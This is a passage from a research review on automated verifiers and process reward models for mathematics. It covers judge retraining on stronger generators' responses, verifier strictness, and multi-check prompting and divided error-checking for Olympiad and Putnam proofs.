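A trained verifier may misjudge responses from strong generators because their errors are subtle, or because it was trained on responses from weaker ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges with 8 and 24 billion parameters on responses from either weak or strong generators. The weak generators solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems in a single attempt, and the strong ones solved 42% to 50%. The judges wrote out their reasoning and chose between a correct and an incorrect response from the same generator.

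In mathematics, every judge trained on weak generators' responses was less accurate on those from strong generators. Retraining on strong generators' responses consistently helped, but the retrained judges were less accurate on weak generators' responses than on strong ones. Familiarity with a generator's responses therefore seems to matter a great deal, since if strong generators' subtle errors were the whole problem, the weak generators' responses should have been easier to judge.

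This is encouraging for PRMs because new training data is easier to obtain than a more capable backbone. The best-known open PRMs were trained on short solutions from models released in 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have retrained one of them on solutions from a 2026 reasoning model and measured how much of the lost accuracy returns.

### Can a weaker verifier be stricter?

Weak verifiers fail mostly by accepting incorrect steps. On *Hard2Verify*, the weakest prompted models accept nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues note that verifiers rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that verification may require some minimum solving ability. But the leniency could also be a tendency that developers can change without making the model better at mathematics.

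*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adjusts a verifier's internal states to change how strict it is. With this adjustment and an optimized prompt, Qwen3-8B scores 72.3 on ProcessBench, slightly above Qwen3-14B at 71.6.

The evidence from prompting is stronger. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters at judging complete proofs of Olympiad problems. The open models' rate of accepting flawed proofs was 13.3 points higher on average, but their rate of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

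The open models often repeated a flawed argument as if it were correct, or filled a gap in the proof without reporting it. One of the new prompts makes use of this gap-filling by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. With a set of 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 known errors at least once, so it had the knowledge needed to recognize them.

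Those prompts also caused more false rejections. Naik and colleagues therefore built a different set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the frontier models, but it requires 12 written checks per proof. Users can't change a discriminative PRM's approach in this way. They can only move its threshold, and moving it to catch more errors also rejects more correct steps.

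Dividing verification into steps can also help a verifier with problems that may be beyond its ability. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a model search a solution for possible errors, both as a whole and in parts, then check each suspected error separately. Confirming a specific error should be easier than finding one. The researchers used older models to imitate problems that exceed a verifier's ability.

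Nie and colleagues want to save experts' time, so they measure how many invalid solutions a verifier can reject while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. On problems from the Putnam competition, voting among repeated checks by GPT-OSS-120B rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions. The divided method rejected 70.4%, and 89.6% after further training of the part that confirms errors. On research-level problems, the corresponding figures were 35.9%, 58.0% and 62.3%. They set the thresholds using the known labels, so a user who had to choose a threshold in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

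These differences matter most when correct solutions are rare. Suppose 5% of a generator's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 95% of those. An expert then reads about 13 accepted solutions for each correct one if the verifier's TNR is 0.384, and about three if it is 0.896.
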